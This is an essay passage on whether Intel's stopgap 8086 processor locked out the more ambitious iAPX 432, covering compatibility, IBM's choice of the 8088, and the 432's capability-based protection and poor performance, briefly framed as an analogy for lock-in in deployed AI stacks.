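# Can a compatible stopgap lock out a better new design? The Intel 8086, the iAPX 432 and deployed AI systems

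## How did Intel's stopgap processor become the standard, and why is it compared with AI?

The Intel 8086 is a microprocessor that Intel released in June 1978. Most personal computers and servers still run on its descendants, known as the x86 family. Intel began the 8086 in 1976 as an interim design, meant to keep its customers for a few years until a much more ambitious processor, the 8800, was ready. The 8800 reached the market in 1981 as the iAPX 432 and sold poorly, and Intel dropped it in 1986. The electronics site All About Circuits gives the usual explanation, which is that the software written for the stopgap grew so fast that no replacement was good enough to justify abandoning it. On that reading, the 8086 is a familiar case of a product that spreads quickly because it works with what people already have, and that people keep using even after a better design arrives.

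People compare the 8086 with AI because companies are already deploying chips, model designs and ways of connecting models to tools, while designs that may be safer are still unfinished. If enough people build on the present versions, switching later could cost more than anyone will pay, even where engineers agree that the newer design is better. Whether the 8086 supports that worry depends on two assumptions in the usual explanation, that the 432 was the better design and that it would have succeeded without the 8086.

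### Compatibility and the cost of leaving

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, copying a value into memory, or jumping to another part of the program. The chip and its software must both follow it, since a program is a sequence of these commands, each coded as a number. Programmers in the 1970s often wrote in assembly language, which gives every command a short name, and used a program called an assembler to turn the names into numbers. The text they wrote is called the source, and the numbers are called machine code, or binary.

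A new chip is source-compatible with an old one if a translator or compiler can turn the old source code into a working program for the new chip. It is binary-compatible if it runs the old machine code unchanged. Users who buy a binary-compatible machine can keep running their existing programs, but if the new chip is only source-compatible, somebody must still have the source code, translate or recompile it, and test the result.

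A standard's installed base is the users, programs and skills already committed to it, and the switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to another standard. Stephen Morse, who designed the 8086's instruction set, explained in a 2008 interview, PC World's *Stephen Morse*, why chip makers care about both. Customers who can carry their programs over to a maker's next chip will tend to stay, while those who have to rewrite everything anyway may as well look at competing chips. Lock-out here means that a better design fails to win users because an earlier one is established, and would have won them otherwise. A design that loses because it is slow or late has not been locked out.

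A deployed AI system has contracts of the same sort at five layers, which together make up the AI stack. The bottom layer is the chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators, which do the arithmetic. The next layer is the programming software, the compilers and libraries that engineers use to program the chips. The model design is the layout of the neural network, which is a transformer in most current language models. The serving interface defines how an application sends requests to a running model and receives answers. The agent interface defines how an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes actions over many steps, finds and calls those tools. Code and working habits accumulate at every layer, though not necessarily equally.

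### The 8800 slips and Morse gets a job

By 1975 Intel was backing the 8800, according to The Chip Letter's *Trillion Dollar Stopgap*. Most chips of the time moved data 8 bits at a time. *Birth of a Standard* (Edwards, 2008) says the 8800 was to go straight to 32 bits and take over work that operating systems normally did in software. Kaufman (1987), who had directed much of Intel's strategic planning in the late 1970s, recalled in *Microprocessor and PC History*, a post to an internet discussion group, that Intel chose not to follow Motorola and others in copying the popular minicomputers onto a chip. Its planners thought that would be only half a step, so they put tens of millions of dollars into the riskier design.

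Morse had joined Intel's software group in May 1975. By his account, the 8800's schedule kept slipping "uncontrollably" while Intel lost ground in the middle of the market to Zilog, a company started by former Intel engineers. Zilog's Z80 ran every instruction of Intel's successful 8-bit chip, the 8080, so customers could switch to Zilog without losing anything. It also added commands, using the twelve instruction codes that Intel had left empty. Intel's managers eventually accepted that they needed something to sell before the 8800 was ready.

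The dates do not quite fit Morse's account. Edwards puts the Z80's release in July 1976, two months after work on the 8086 began, so Intel cannot have started the project in response to sales lost to the Z80. Either its managers saw the chip coming, or Morse, speaking more than thirty years later, confused two stages of the rivalry. The 8800's slipping schedule is the more reliable of his two reasons.

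Morse had meanwhile written an evaluation of the 8800, last revised on 14 April 1976, which concluded that the processor would be too slow. By his account, management chose him to design the 8086 because of this criticism. Intel therefore had a written warning from one of its own engineers before anyone had specified any of the 8086's instructions.

Terry Opdendyk, who headed the software group, asked Morse to design the instruction set. Until then, Intel's hardware engineers had done this work, putting in whatever features fitted on the chip. Morse started instead from what would make software efficient. He began work with the project manager, Bill Pohlman, in May 1976 and issued the first version of the specification on 13 August. Jim McKevitt, a logic designer, then worked out how to implement it in hardware and sent back whatever was too expensive to build. Another software engineer,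 Bruce Ravenel, helped refine the later versions.

Management had set only two requirements. The chip had to be "somehow 8080-compatible", so that Intel could tell customers that their assembly-language programs would carry over, and it had to address at least 128 KB of memory, because one customer's application no longer fitted in the 8080's 64 KB. Otherwise Morse was free to design it as he liked, because "nobody expected the design to live long". He thinks that if Intel's managers had guessed how long it would last, they would have given the job to a committee and the chip would have come out much later.

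Although the 8086 was a stopgap, its designers gave some thought to its successors. Morse recalls that Intel left a few of the chip's working instructions out of the manuals because he and his colleagues saw no sensible way to carry them into future processors and did not want customers to depend on them.

### What 8080 compatibility meant in practice

The 8086 was source-compatible with the 8080 but not binary-compatible. *Intel Microprocessors* (Morse, Ravenel and colleagues, 1980), a history of the chips by their designers, says the aim was to let customers reassemble existing 8080 software and run it correctly. The designers therefore made the 8080's registers (the small stores inside a processor that hold the numbers it is working on) and instructions a logical subset of the 8086's. They did not attempt strict compatibility where it would have made the design worse.

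The 8086 could not run 8080 programs in binary form. On the 8080, for example, the machine code 78 (in hexadecimal) copies register B into register A, but the 8086 executes it as the start of a conditional jump, so an 8080 program would go wrong almost at once. Intel advertised a translator that converted the source code instead. It replaced MOV A,B with MOV AL,CH, which does the same thing with the corresponding 8086 registers but assembles to two bytes instead of one. Dave House, who ran Intel's microprocessor division from 1978, told the Computer History Museum's *Intel Crush Oral History Panel* (2014) that the 8086 had to be "culturally compatible" with its predecessor.

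Intel's customers had faced a change of machine code before. The 8080 of 1974 kept all the instructions of the earlier 8008 but gave many of them new codes, so customers could carry their programs over but had to replace the memory chips that held them. Only the 8085 of 1976 ran its predecessor's machine code unchanged, so its designers could add instructions only in the twelve codes the 8080 had left free. Intel made full binary compatibility from each generation to the next its settled practice only after the 8086.

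Memory was the place where the old design pressed hardest on the new one. The 8086 works with 16-bit numbers, and a 16-bit number can distinguish only 65,536 addresses, the same 64 KB as before. Morse's team got past the limit by combining two such numbers:

physical address = 16 × segment + offset

The segment says where a block of memory begins, and the offset says how far into the block to go. The segment is multiplied by 16 and added to the offset, so segment 1,000 and offset 5 give the address 16,005. The result is 20 bits long, enough for about a million bytes, which comfortably met the requirement. If all the segments are set to zero, the address is just the offset and memory looks exactly like an 8080's, so a translated program could ignore segments. Morse and colleagues considered multiplying by 256 instead, which would have given 16 MB. They rejected this because the package had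 no spare pins for the longer addresses, memory would have broken up into wasteful pieces, and a megabyte seemed plenty. Programmers writing anything large had to manage their data in blocks of at most 64 KB, which became the most common complaint about the chip.

The 8086 also inherited a smaller feature, its byte order, from a computer terminal called the Datapoint 2200. When the 8086 stores a two-byte number in memory, it puts the low half first, so hexadecimal 1234 becomes 34 followed by 12. In late 1969 the terminal's maker, Computer Terminal Corporation (later Datapoint), hired Intel to make a chip for the terminal's processor. The processor was to be bit-serial, meaning that it handled a number one bit at a time. It had to start from the lowest bit because addition carries from lower bits to higher ones, so the natural order was to store the low part first. Intel offered to put the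 entire processor on one chip, the future 8008, but took so long that the terminal company went ahead with its own serial version, which the 8008 then had to match. Datapoint never used the 8008, according to the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Intel 8008 microprocessor oral history panel* (2006). Intel sold the chip to other customers with the byte order unchanged.

The 8080 and the 8086 kept the byte order, although neither needed it, since they handled whole bytes at once. Morse and colleagues wrote in 1980 that the inverted storage "was to haunt all processors evolved from the 8008". In the PC World interview, Morse blamed "some obsessive desire to maintain strict 8080 compatibility" and said that nobody would have objected if he had dropped it. MicroDesign Resources also traces the 8086's registers to the set that Intel adopted for the 8008 to stay close to Datapoint's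 machine. These holdovers did little harm, but x86 chips still use a convention that suited one customer's circuit in 1969, even though that circuit stopped mattering more than half a century ago.

### Selling a chip that engineers did not want

The 8086 went on sale on 8 June 1978 and drew little attention. It was the first of the main 16-bit microprocessors, but customers took longer to design products around 16-bit chips than around 8-bit ones, and within about a year they could compare it with Motorola's 68000 and Zilog's Z8000. House told the Crush panel that the 8086 commonly came third of the three. Programmers particularly liked the 68000, which let them treat memory as one continuous stretch and had general-purpose registers like those of a minicomputer. At the end of 1979, Don Buckhout, a sales manager in New York, sent headquarters an eight-page telex about the business Intel was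 losing.

Intel responded with Operation Crush, a sales campaign that ran through 1980. Bill Davidow, the executive in charge, and his committee concluded that they could not win an argument about registers and addresses. Salesmen therefore bypassed the programmers and told chief executives and heads of engineering that choosing a processor family was a decision for the next ten years. They promoted the products that went with the chip: support chips, ready-made circuit boards, compilers, and an emulator that plugged into the processor's socket and let engineers watch their software run in the real machine. Intel spent about $2 million on advertising, having never before spent more than a few hundred thousand, and promised a trip to Tahiti to salesmen who met their quotas. It aimed for 2,000 design wins, meaning commitments from customers to build a product around the chip, and got more than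 2,300.

As part of the campaign, Intel broke its own rule against discussing unreleased chips and handed out a catalogue of coming ones, including the 80186 and 80286, with the promise that 8086 software would run on them unchanged. Regis McKenna, whose firm handled the publicity, had notes from December 1979 that give one objective as establishing the 8086 as the architecture of the 1980s. Yet House told the same panel that the 432 was then still Intel's official next-generation product. So Intel's sales department was promising successors to the stopgap in writing while other people in the company were finishing its intended replacement.

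The panel may overstate what the campaign achieved, since its members had run the campaign and were celebrating it more than thirty years later. They usually counted a design win when a customer bought a development system or a board, and the chip's product manager remembered executives asking well into the 1980s where the money from all these wins was. He said it came with the copies of the IBM PC in 1983 or 1984. House knew of no direct link between Crush and IBM's decision.

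### Why IBM chose the 8088

The IBM PC used the 8088, a variant of the 8086 with the same internal design and instruction set. Its data bus, which connects it to other chips, is 8 bits wide instead of 16, so a 16-bit number travels in two steps. This makes the 8088 slower, but the narrower bus let it work with the cheap support chips that already existed for Intel's 8-bit processors. Morse, who left Intel in March 1979, first heard of the 8088 a few weeks later, when it was about to ship.

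IBM's team assembled in Boca Raton, Florida, in the late summer of 1980 and announced the finished machine on 12 August 1981. Bradley (1990), an engineer who wrote the PC's control software, lists four requirements for the processor. It had to address more than 64 KB of memory, be available immediately and in quantity along with its support chips, be familiar to the engineers, who had no time to learn a new one, and have an operating system and application software. The Boca Raton engineers had just built the DataMaster, a business computer based on Intel's 8085. Microsoft had already moved its BASIC programming language from the 8080 to the 8086, which was fairly easy because, in Bradley's words, the newer design was "a straightforward map" from the older. Bradley did not make the decision. He told Thomsen, in *IBM PC*, that he had been a mid-to-high-level engineer, not a manager or strategist,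 so his list is best read as an engineer's view of the choice.

Lewis Eggebrecht, who led the design team, gave similar reasons but put more weight on cost. His reasons come from a 1990 book that *why 8088?* (Katz, 1999) partly quotes and partly paraphrases. Eggebrecht called the 68000 an excellent design, but objected that its 16-bit bus needed more circuitry and more memory chips in the smallest version of the machine, and that its support chips and software tools were not as good.

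The memory objection arose because a 16-bit bus would have needed twice as many memory chips. The PC used chips that each held 16K single bits, and it stored one extra checking bit with every byte. An 8-bit bus therefore needed nine chips, which provided 16 KB, the memory of the cheapest PC. A 16-bit bus would have needed eighteen, so the cheapest PC would have had twice the memory whether or not the buyer wanted it.

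The 68000 was not ready when IBM needed it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History Panel on the Development and Promotion of the Motorola 68000* (2007), Motorola's engineers recalled that the first samples went out in 1979. The chip cost about $125 even in volume, and its large 64-pin ceramic package alone cost Motorola more than $75. EEJournal's *How the Intel 8088 Got Its Bus* adds that IBM wanted a part in full production with a second manufacturer, which the 68000 could not yet offer. Tom Gunter, who led the 68000 team, said that Motorola had refused to make a version with an 8-bit bus, although in retrospect the conversion would have taken one person less than a month. Motorola did eventually sell the 68000 for much less, but too late for IBM. When Steve Jobs asked for it at $15 for the Macintosh, Motorola agreed to a falling scale of prices, and the first million units averaged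 $14.76.

House recalled that IBM wanted to pay $5 for the processor. By his account, contracts with other customers kept Intel from selling the 8086 at that price, but the 8088 had a different part number and so avoided the restriction. Kaufman agrees that the pricing was a matter of policy. He says the 8088 cost more to make than the 8086, but Intel sold it for much less to develop the market. House also suggested that he took the 8-bit version off the shelf to win IBM's business. That is harder to accept, because Morse had the chip close to shipping in spring 1979, more than a year before the Boca Raton team existed.

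Compatibility explains only some of these reasons. It explains why a BASIC was ready and why engineers who knew the 8085 found the chip familiar. Compatibility with existing support chips also explains part of the cost advantage. Kaufman would put the software first. Intel had worked hard to get 8-bit programs converted, and he thought they gave the 8086 family its "kick-start" because they were most of what was available for small computers. He also claimed that a complete set of support chips was on sale from the first day. House and the product manager remembered the newer ones as late, so the claim is probably true only of the older 8-bit parts. Price and volume production had nothing to do with compatibility with the 8080. An equally compatible chip that was only at the sampling stage would have failed IBM's test.

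IBM passed over Motorola's 68000 for the PC. None of the IBM engineers' accounts mentions the 432, which came to market in the same year as the PC. If that choice shut out a better processor, it affected the 68000 immediately and the 432 later and indirectly, through the software people wrote for the PC.

That software came quickly. IBM had expected to sell about 250,000 machines over five years, and Bradley recalls single months in which it sold nearly that many. Because the PC used parts that anyone could buy, other companies built copies that ran the same programs, and every copy needed a processor with the 8086's instruction set. Even so, the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) records a dispute inside Intel, in the year or so after 1981, about what should come next. One proposal was a new architecture that broke binary compatibility,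 and another was a second-generation 432. Staying fully compatible was "kind of in the background, not really official", but that idea became the 386, and binary compatibility has held since. Edwards wrote in 2008 that an assembly-language program from 1978 would run unmodified on Intel's latest processor, 180,000 times faster.

### Zilog's mistake, and Morse's verdict

Morse's best evidence that compatibility mattered is what happened to Zilog. The Z80 had taken Intel's customers because it ran their programs. For its 16-bit chip, the Z8000, Zilog decided it was well enough known to start afresh with a design that could not run Z80 software. Its customers now had to convert or rewrite their programs whichever 16-bit chip they bought. Morse says this left them free to look around, and they chose the 8086. He thinks a compatible successor to the Z80 might have changed the outcome. Eggebrecht's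 reasons at IBM partly support this view. He saw the Z8000 as a totally different architecture with no good path for existing software.

The case is not a clean test, though, because Zilog had other troubles, any of which might have caused a compatible chip to fail as well. According to EEJournal, Zilog's founder, Federico Faggin, thought IBM passed over the Z8000 because Zilog belonged to the oil company Exxon, which was moving into office products and looked like a competitor. House, passing on what a former Zilog software manager had told him, said the firm was trying to match Intel product for product and did not have the people to write the software. Zilog was also competing against Intel's Crush sales campaign.

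Motorola's record also suggests that compatibility with an earlier chip was not decisive. The 68000 team paid little attention to Motorola's earlier 8-bit chip, the 6800, and the 68000 still did well for years. Apple used it in the Macintosh, and Apollo, Sun and Hewlett-Packard built their engineering workstations around it. But its users had no shared body of software. Kaufman pointed out that each manufacturer devised its own way of managing memory, so no two 68000 systems were really compatible. Gunter said the lack of a common software base was the thing he would change if he could do it over. Sharing an instruction set was evidently not enough to create one large installed base. The PC and its copies also shared an operating system and nearly identical hardware.

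Morse told PC World that "[a]ny bright engineer could have designed the processor". He said another engineer's instruction set would probably have looked radically different, but it would have had Intel's backing, and all PCs would now be based on it instead. He said he was in the right place at the right time. Bradley shifts the credit from Intel to IBM. He joked to Edwards that if IBM had picked the 68000, the industry would have ended up with a "WinOla duopoly" of Windows and Motorola.

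Read as a claim about Intel's backing, Morse's remark goes too far, because Intel also backed the 432, for longer and with far more money. The remark also fits poorly with his account of the Z8000, in which the ability to carry old programs forward decided the outcome. It is easier to defend if "any" means any design that met the two requirements of 1976 and was in volume production, at a low price, by the time IBM was looking for a processor. Among those designs, the details of the instruction set probably made very little difference to which one spread.

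## Was the iAPX 432 really the better design?

Intel wanted the 432 to be a mainframe on a few chips. Mainframes of the 1970s kept different users' programs apart, and their operating systems decided which program ran next, passed messages between programs and handed out memory. Intel moved much of this work into the processor. According to Levy, in *The Intel iAPX 432*, Intel's engineers set out in 1975 to build in silicon something like Hydra, an experimental operating system from Carnegie Mellon University. The 8086 offered nothing comparable. A program running on it could load any segment number and then read or overwrite any byte in memory, including those of the operating system.

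The 432 had far better protection than the 8086, but it was slower, more expensive and less ready. Engineers still disagree about whether the protection made it slow.

### How the 432 protected memory

Everything in a 432 system is an object, including blocks of data, procedures, running programs and the processor itself. Programs never use memory addresses. A program can reach an object only if it holds an access descriptor (Intel's name for a capability) for it. An access descriptor is a token that identifies the object and specifies what its holder may do with it, and programs cannot forge one.

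An access descriptor is 32 bits long. It contains two 12-bit index numbers, and the remaining bits record rights, such as the right to read or write. Each object also has a single 16-byte record that gives its type, length and starting address in memory. These records sit in object tables, and a master table, the Object Table Directory, holds the location of each object table.

Suppose a program wants to read byte 100 of some object. The processor then does the following:

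1. It takes from the instruction the position of an access descriptor and the number 100. It fetches the descriptor and checks that it includes the right to read.
2. It looks up the first index in the Object Table Directory, which gives the location of an object table.
3. It looks up the second index in that table and finds the object's record. Say the object starts at address 200,000 and is 512 bytes long.
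4. It checks that byte 100 lies within the 512 bytes, adds 100 to the starting address, and reads the byte at 200,100.

If the program had tried to read byte 600 or to write with a read-only descriptor, the processor would have stopped the operation and jumped to a fault-handling routine. Because of these checks, one read can take four trips to memory instead of one. Levy thought this was less serious than it sounds. Apart from the first fetch, the lookups add about as much overhead as those of virtual memory, which large computers already used to translate a program's addresses into physical ones. The 432 also kept recent translations in caches, which are small, fast stores on the chip, so it did not have to repeat every lookup.

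The scheme works only if programs cannot forge descriptors. Intel's engineers divided every object into a data part, for numbers and text, and an access part, for descriptors. Ordinary instructions work only on the data part, and a separate set of instructions copies descriptors or removes rights from them. A program can read a descriptor's bits by copying them into a data part, but the processor will not accept that copy as a descriptor.

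Shirriff (2023), in *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor*, writes that these checks made buffer overruns impossible. In a buffer overrun, a program writes past the end of the space set aside for something, such as a user's name, and damages whatever is next to it. Attackers have long used this mistake to take over computers. Applegate and Coates (1982), in *The Intel 432/670 and Ada Performance Benchmarks*, a thesis by two officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, note that the 432 could also refuse to run data as instructions. The hardware tracked the type of every object, so an attacker could not send in code disguised as data and have the machine run it.

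The 432 also dealt with dangling references. These arise when a program gives up an object but keeps a descriptor for it, and later uses that descriptor to reach whatever the system has since put in the same place. The system reclaimed a long-lived object's memory only once no descriptors for the object remained. Short-lived objects needed something faster, so the designers gave every procedure call a level number, one higher than its caller's, and gave every object the level of the call that created it. The hardware would not store a descriptor for a level 5 object inside an object of level 4 or lower. When the level 5 call ended, its objects disappeared together with every place that could have held a descriptor for them.

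Programmers could use the same mechanism to divide up their own software. For example, a programmer writing a bank account module could let other programs call its deposit procedure without giving them a descriptor for the account records. When called, the procedure received the descriptors for the entire module, so it could update the records. The operating system worked the same way. Levy notes that it had no special privileges, and that a part of it could create processes only if it held the descriptor for doing so. On most computers, by contrast, someone who breaks into the core of the operating system controls everything.

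The 432's hardware protection had limits. It checked the boundaries of an object but not of the fields inside it, so a program could still run past the end of one field into the next. A program could also do harm with rights it legitimately held. Some of the protection was redundant, because Ada, the programming language Intel chose for the 432, already checks array indexes in software.

The evidence for the 432's protection is also mostly theoretical. Applegate and Coates compared the processor with nine requirements that a joint US Army and Navy committee drew up in the mid-1970s for a standard military computer, including that experimental programs must not endanger working ones. They judged that it met or exceeded most of the nine, and named its lack of hardware interrupts as the exception. But The Chip Letter's *iAPX432* found no trace online of any useful software written for the processor,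 so nobody learned how its protection would hold up against years of use and attacks. The 432 was still clearly the better design in this respect, because the 8086 had no memory protection.

### How slow was it?

In 1982 Hansen and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *A Performance Evaluation of the Intel iAPX 432*, which grew out of a student project. They timed four short programs on the 432, the 8086, the Motorola 68000 and the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) cites this work as finding that the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX on such programs. Shirriff adds that the 432 performed much worse than its competitors and even the 8086. The VAX was far more expensive than any microprocessor system, but Intel had invited the comparison by calling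 the 432 a "micromainframe".

The 432 was slower because it did much less in each clock cycle. Its clock speed was comparable to the others. Intel sold 432 chips rated at between 4 and 8 MHz, while the VAX ran at 5 MHz and the 8086 came in versions from 5 to 10 MHz. The Chip Letter puts the 432 at about a quarter of the speed of Intel's 80286, the 1982 successor to the 8086.

These tests had two weaknesses. The programs were short, whereas Intel had designed the 432 for large systems in which many programs run together. They were also written in Ada, so the results reflect the quality of Intel's compiler as well as the chip. Applegate and Coates had a good answer to the second objection. Intel offered no assembler for the 432 and had said that it did not intend to, so users could not write faster code by hand and would be limited to the speed of compiled Ada.

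The 68000 is the most useful machine in the Berkeley comparison for judging lock-out, because it could not run 8080 or 8086 programs and its makers had no help from Intel's installed base. It was still faster than the 432 and went on sale earlier. Even if Intel had never made the 8086, a company looking for an advanced microprocessor in 1981 would have had a good reason not to choose the 432.

### Where the time went

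Colwell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon wanted to know whether the protection was to blame. They used Intel's microsimulator, which traces what the 432 does in each clock cycle, to run the kind of small benchmarks on which the processor had done so badly. They found several separate problems.

The Ada compiler did almost no optimisation. It made the processor repeatedly recalculate values that were slow to compute, and unnecessarily change the set of objects it could access.

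Memory was another bottleneck. The 432 had no data cache, no registers that programs could use, and no way to write a constant such as 7 directly into an instruction, so it had to go to memory for almost everything. It sent addresses and data in turn over the same 16 pins, and Intel's development system connected it to memory by a bus designed more for reliability than for speed. On the benchmarks, the processor spent 25 to 40% of its time waiting.

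Procedure calls were slow because every call set up a new protected context, the set of descriptors that a procedure may use. Levy reports that a call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes and just under 100 on the later version, in which the operating system prepared contexts in advance. At 8 MHz, 100 microseconds is 800 clock cycles, while the 8086 needs a few dozen for a simple call and return. Even so, Colwell and colleagues estimated that using an unprotected call where appropriate would have made Dhrystone, a test program meant to resemble ordinary software, only 20% faster.

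The odd instruction format mattered least. Instructions were 6 to 321 bits long and could start at any bit in memory, so the processor had to decode them piece by piece. It lost only 3% of its time to this, although the share would have grown if Intel had fixed the other problems.

Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen published a fuller analysis in 1988, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*. In the passage that The Chip Letter quotes, they attributed a loss of 25 to 35% of the 432's potential throughput (the work it could do in a given time) to the compiler. They attributed another 5 to 10% to what they called implementation inefficiencies, such as the missing constants and the odd instruction lengths. They considered these losses "essentially unrelated to instruction set complexity or object orientation". They then simulated a 432 with plausible improvements, including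 wider buses and some registers, and gained another 35 to 45%.

According to the summary of the same paper in Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, the 432's style of object orientation still slowed it down by a factor of two to three, even with all the corrections and additions.

If the first two losses simply add up, the 432 was delivering 55 to 70% of its potential, and removing them would have made it 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. The other improvements would have brought the total speedup to between 1.9 and 2.6 times. The 432 had taken 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX, so it would then have taken about 4 to 10 times as long. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different programs and probably from different versions of the chip. But it fits Shirriff's summary of the 1988 paper, which is that Intel could have made the 432 a good deal faster without catching up with rival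 processors of the time.

### The pi test of 2026

In May 2026 Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* described a test on real hardware that seems to favor the 432. The hobbyist MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a small computer around the two chips that make up the 432's main processor and used it to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. The program used a spigot algorithm, which produces digits one at a time using only whole-number arithmetic. An 8086 running the same algorithm took 2.5 times as long. The hobbyist suggested that the 432's poor reputation had more to do with its compiler than with its basic design.

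The result shows that the 432 was not slow at everything, but the test left out most of what made it slow. The hobbyist wrote the code by hand, with some optimisations, and confirmed in a comment under the article that it ran in a single context. It therefore spent no time on protected procedure calls. It also used the simpler, direct form of addressing. David Chisnall, a computer scientist, objected in an online discussion of the article that a pi benchmark is almost all arithmetic and involves no memory management. The arithmetic probably suited the 432 as well, because the 432 has instructions for 32-bit numbers, while an 8086 programmer has to build 32-bit operations from 16-bit ones.

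Hackaday does not give the clock speeds, which could change the comparison considerably. If the 432 ran at 8 MHz and the 8086 at its original 5 MHz, the faster clock would account for a factor of 1.6, and the 432 would be about 1.6 times as fast per cycle. If the clock speeds were equal, it would be 2.5 times as fast per cycle.

The compiler also cannot account for the whole difference between this test and the earlier ones. On the 1988 figures, removing the compiler's losses would have made the 432 at most about one and a half times as fast, which is too little to move it from well behind the 8086 to well ahead. Much of the difference must come from the choice of program. In any case, the test shows what a skilled person can get out of the chip today, using a form of code that Intel did not support when it sold the chip.

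### Bad execution or a bad idea?

Colwell defended the concept for years. Smotherman reproduces two posts from 1995 in which Colwell called the 432 "a wonderful research project masquerading as a bad product" and said it was slow not because of object orientation but "because it got some basic things wrong." Colwell also rejected the explanation of Gordon Bell, who had led computer design at DEC, that the table lookups were bound to make the machine far too slow. The 432 could store only four address translations at a time and needed a long chain of lookups to get another, but Colwell had never seen this slow it much in simulations.

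If Colwell was right, the check on each memory access, which is the core of the protection, took fairly little time. But Colwell and colleagues had written in 1985 that the simulator was too unwieldy for large programs. Four translations may well be enough for a small benchmark, which uses few objects, but a large system would use thousands of objects and would probably need new translations much more often. Intel had built the 432 for large systems, so the simulations are least informative about the work it was designed to do.

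Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, a post to a mailing list about old computers, also holds that the architecture slowed the machine little compared with the way Intel implemented it. But Smith was summarising Colwell's work, so this is not independent evidence. Smith adds that limits on the size of chip Intel could make in the late 1970s forced some of the bad choices, while others seem to have come from poor analysis.

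In *Revisiting the Intel 432*, an essay written about twenty years after the 1988 paper, Cantrill calls that paper one of his favourites but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that the object machinery took up so much of the chip, and presumably of the designers' attention and budget, that they left out the ordinary things that make a processor fast. The 432 had no data cache, no instruction cache and no registers. Instructions could contain no constants except 0 and 1, which the designers thought would cover nearly every need. Programs were therefore longer and had to access memory more often, which was slow. Colwell treated these faults as separate from the concept, but Cantrill blames them on "a rigid and foolish adherence to the concepts".

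The details partly support each of them. The missing constants fit Cantrill's explanation. Levy writes that the 432 kept each module's constants in a separate object, which the program had to reach through a descriptor. The designers were therefore applying their general rule where it gave very little protection. The slow calls also fit, although Cantrill himself blames the compiler for giving every function its own protected environment. Colwell and colleagues wrote that the designers had left users no choice, and Levy agrees that the hardware built a new context on every call, even between two procedures of the same module, because the designers held that each procedure should have its own address space. But the unoptimised Ada code, the slow bus and the odd instruction lengths had no obvious connection with protection.

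Chisnall's explanation falls between the two. He argues that Intel built support for high-level language features into the chip without properly involving the compiler's writers. A compiler speeds up a program by rearranging and combining small steps, which it cannot do inside one large instruction. If he is right, the better compiler that Colwell had in mind would have been harder to write than the percentages suggest.

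Intel's later work is the best evidence that the 432's approach to protection could have been built into a better chip. Shirriff describes a version of the i960, a processor Intel announced in 1988, that kept access descriptors and nearly all of the 432's instructions but had plenty of registers and a simple, fixed instruction length. Protection of this kind is evidently compatible with registers, which modern capability hardware also has. But the i960's designers could draw on seven more years of progress in chip-making, while the 432's designers had to fit everything into what Intel could manufacture around 1980.

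Morse warned in April 1976 that the processor would be too slow, which supports Cantrill's view. He cannot have been judging the Ada compiler, because by Shirriff's account Intel settled on Ada only in 1979. The design changed a good deal after his report, so he was not assessing the exact product that Intel sold. But he gave the warning before the 8086 existed, so the stopgap's success cannot have caused the problem.

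Colwell and Cantrill disagree less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Colwell asked whether a processor with this kind of protection has to be slow. It probably has to be somewhat slower, by a factor of two or three in the 432's case, but the 432 was slower than that. Cantrill asked why this particular team produced such a slow processor, and the team's commitment to a single grand idea is a convincing part of the answer. The distinction made no difference to the 432's customers, because the chip on sale was slow whatever the reason.

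### Price and readiness

At launch, the three-chip set cost $1,500 and an evaluation kit $4,250, according to The Chip Letter. IBM was hoping to pay $5 for the 8088. To develop software on that kit, according to the magazine *Byte*, a customer also needed Intel's Ada compiler, which cost $30,000 and ran only on a VAX or an IBM 370 mainframe, and $50,000 of equipment to transfer the finished program to the kit. The total was $84,250, not counting the VAX. Applegate and Coates had to compile their programs on a VAX, send them to an Intel development system, and then send them to the 432.

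Some of this cost would have come down if the 432 had sold well, as the price of Motorola's 68000 did. But the 432's price could not have fallen as far, because the design needed more silicon. Its main processor was too big for one chip, so Intel split it across two, and a third chip handled input and output. The Chip Letter counts about 146,000 transistors in the three chips, about thirty times as many as in the 8080.

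Even the three chips did not make a complete computer, because the 432 left all input and output to a separate conventional processor with its own memory. Levy gives the 8086 as an example of such a processor, so a company that chose the 432 over the 8086 might have bought an 8086 as well.

Bill Lattin, who came from Motorola to run the iAPX 432 project, told Gordon Moore, then Intel's president, that the design was extremely complex and that he could not tell how good it was. Moore thought the new processor would take Intel into the computer business, and he reassured Lattin. Lattin moved to Portland, Oregon, with seventeen engineers in March 1977, and the project kept growing. According to Levy, designing and laying out the chips alone took more than 100 person-years. In a 1981 article for *Electronics* magazine, the lead engineer and the team's manager called the project the largest investment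 Intel had ever made in a single program. Intel eventually admitted to spending about $25 million, while other estimates go up to $100 million.

The Chip Letter argues that the plan itself caused the delay. The number of transistors that fitted on a chip was doubling about every eighteen months, so a design thirty times the size of the 8080 needed about five doublings, or seven and a half years. Intel finished in six years only by spreading the design over several chips. The delays that led Intel to start the 8086 therefore resulted largely from how much it had tried to put into the 432.

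Intel still announced the product too early. Levy thinks it probably failed commercially in part because of "premature (and somewhat overzealous) marketing" before the chips and software were ready. *Byte* reported that Intel expected to sell 10,000 chip sets in the first year, but by 1983 universities and customers had little more than 100 systems between them. Later versions made calls faster and stored data and descriptors together, so the processor had fewer separate blocks of memory to set up, but Smith considers these changes too little, too late. Moore later accepted much of the responsibility, saying Intel had been "so aggressive that the performance was way below par".

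Even without the 8086, the 432 would have been slow, expensive and unfinished, and its customers could have bought a 68000 instead. The 8086 had been on sale for three years by 1981, which must have made the 432 harder to sell. But at most, the 8086 locked out a corrected 432 that Intel had not yet built.

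## When can an established standard keep out a better one?

By the early 1980s a corrected 432 would have had to compete with a growing amount of 8086 software. Economists have built models in which an early lead like this decides which of two standards survives, even when the losing one would have served people better. They agree that this can happen but disagree about how often it does and what evidence would prove that it had.

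### How a small lead becomes permanent

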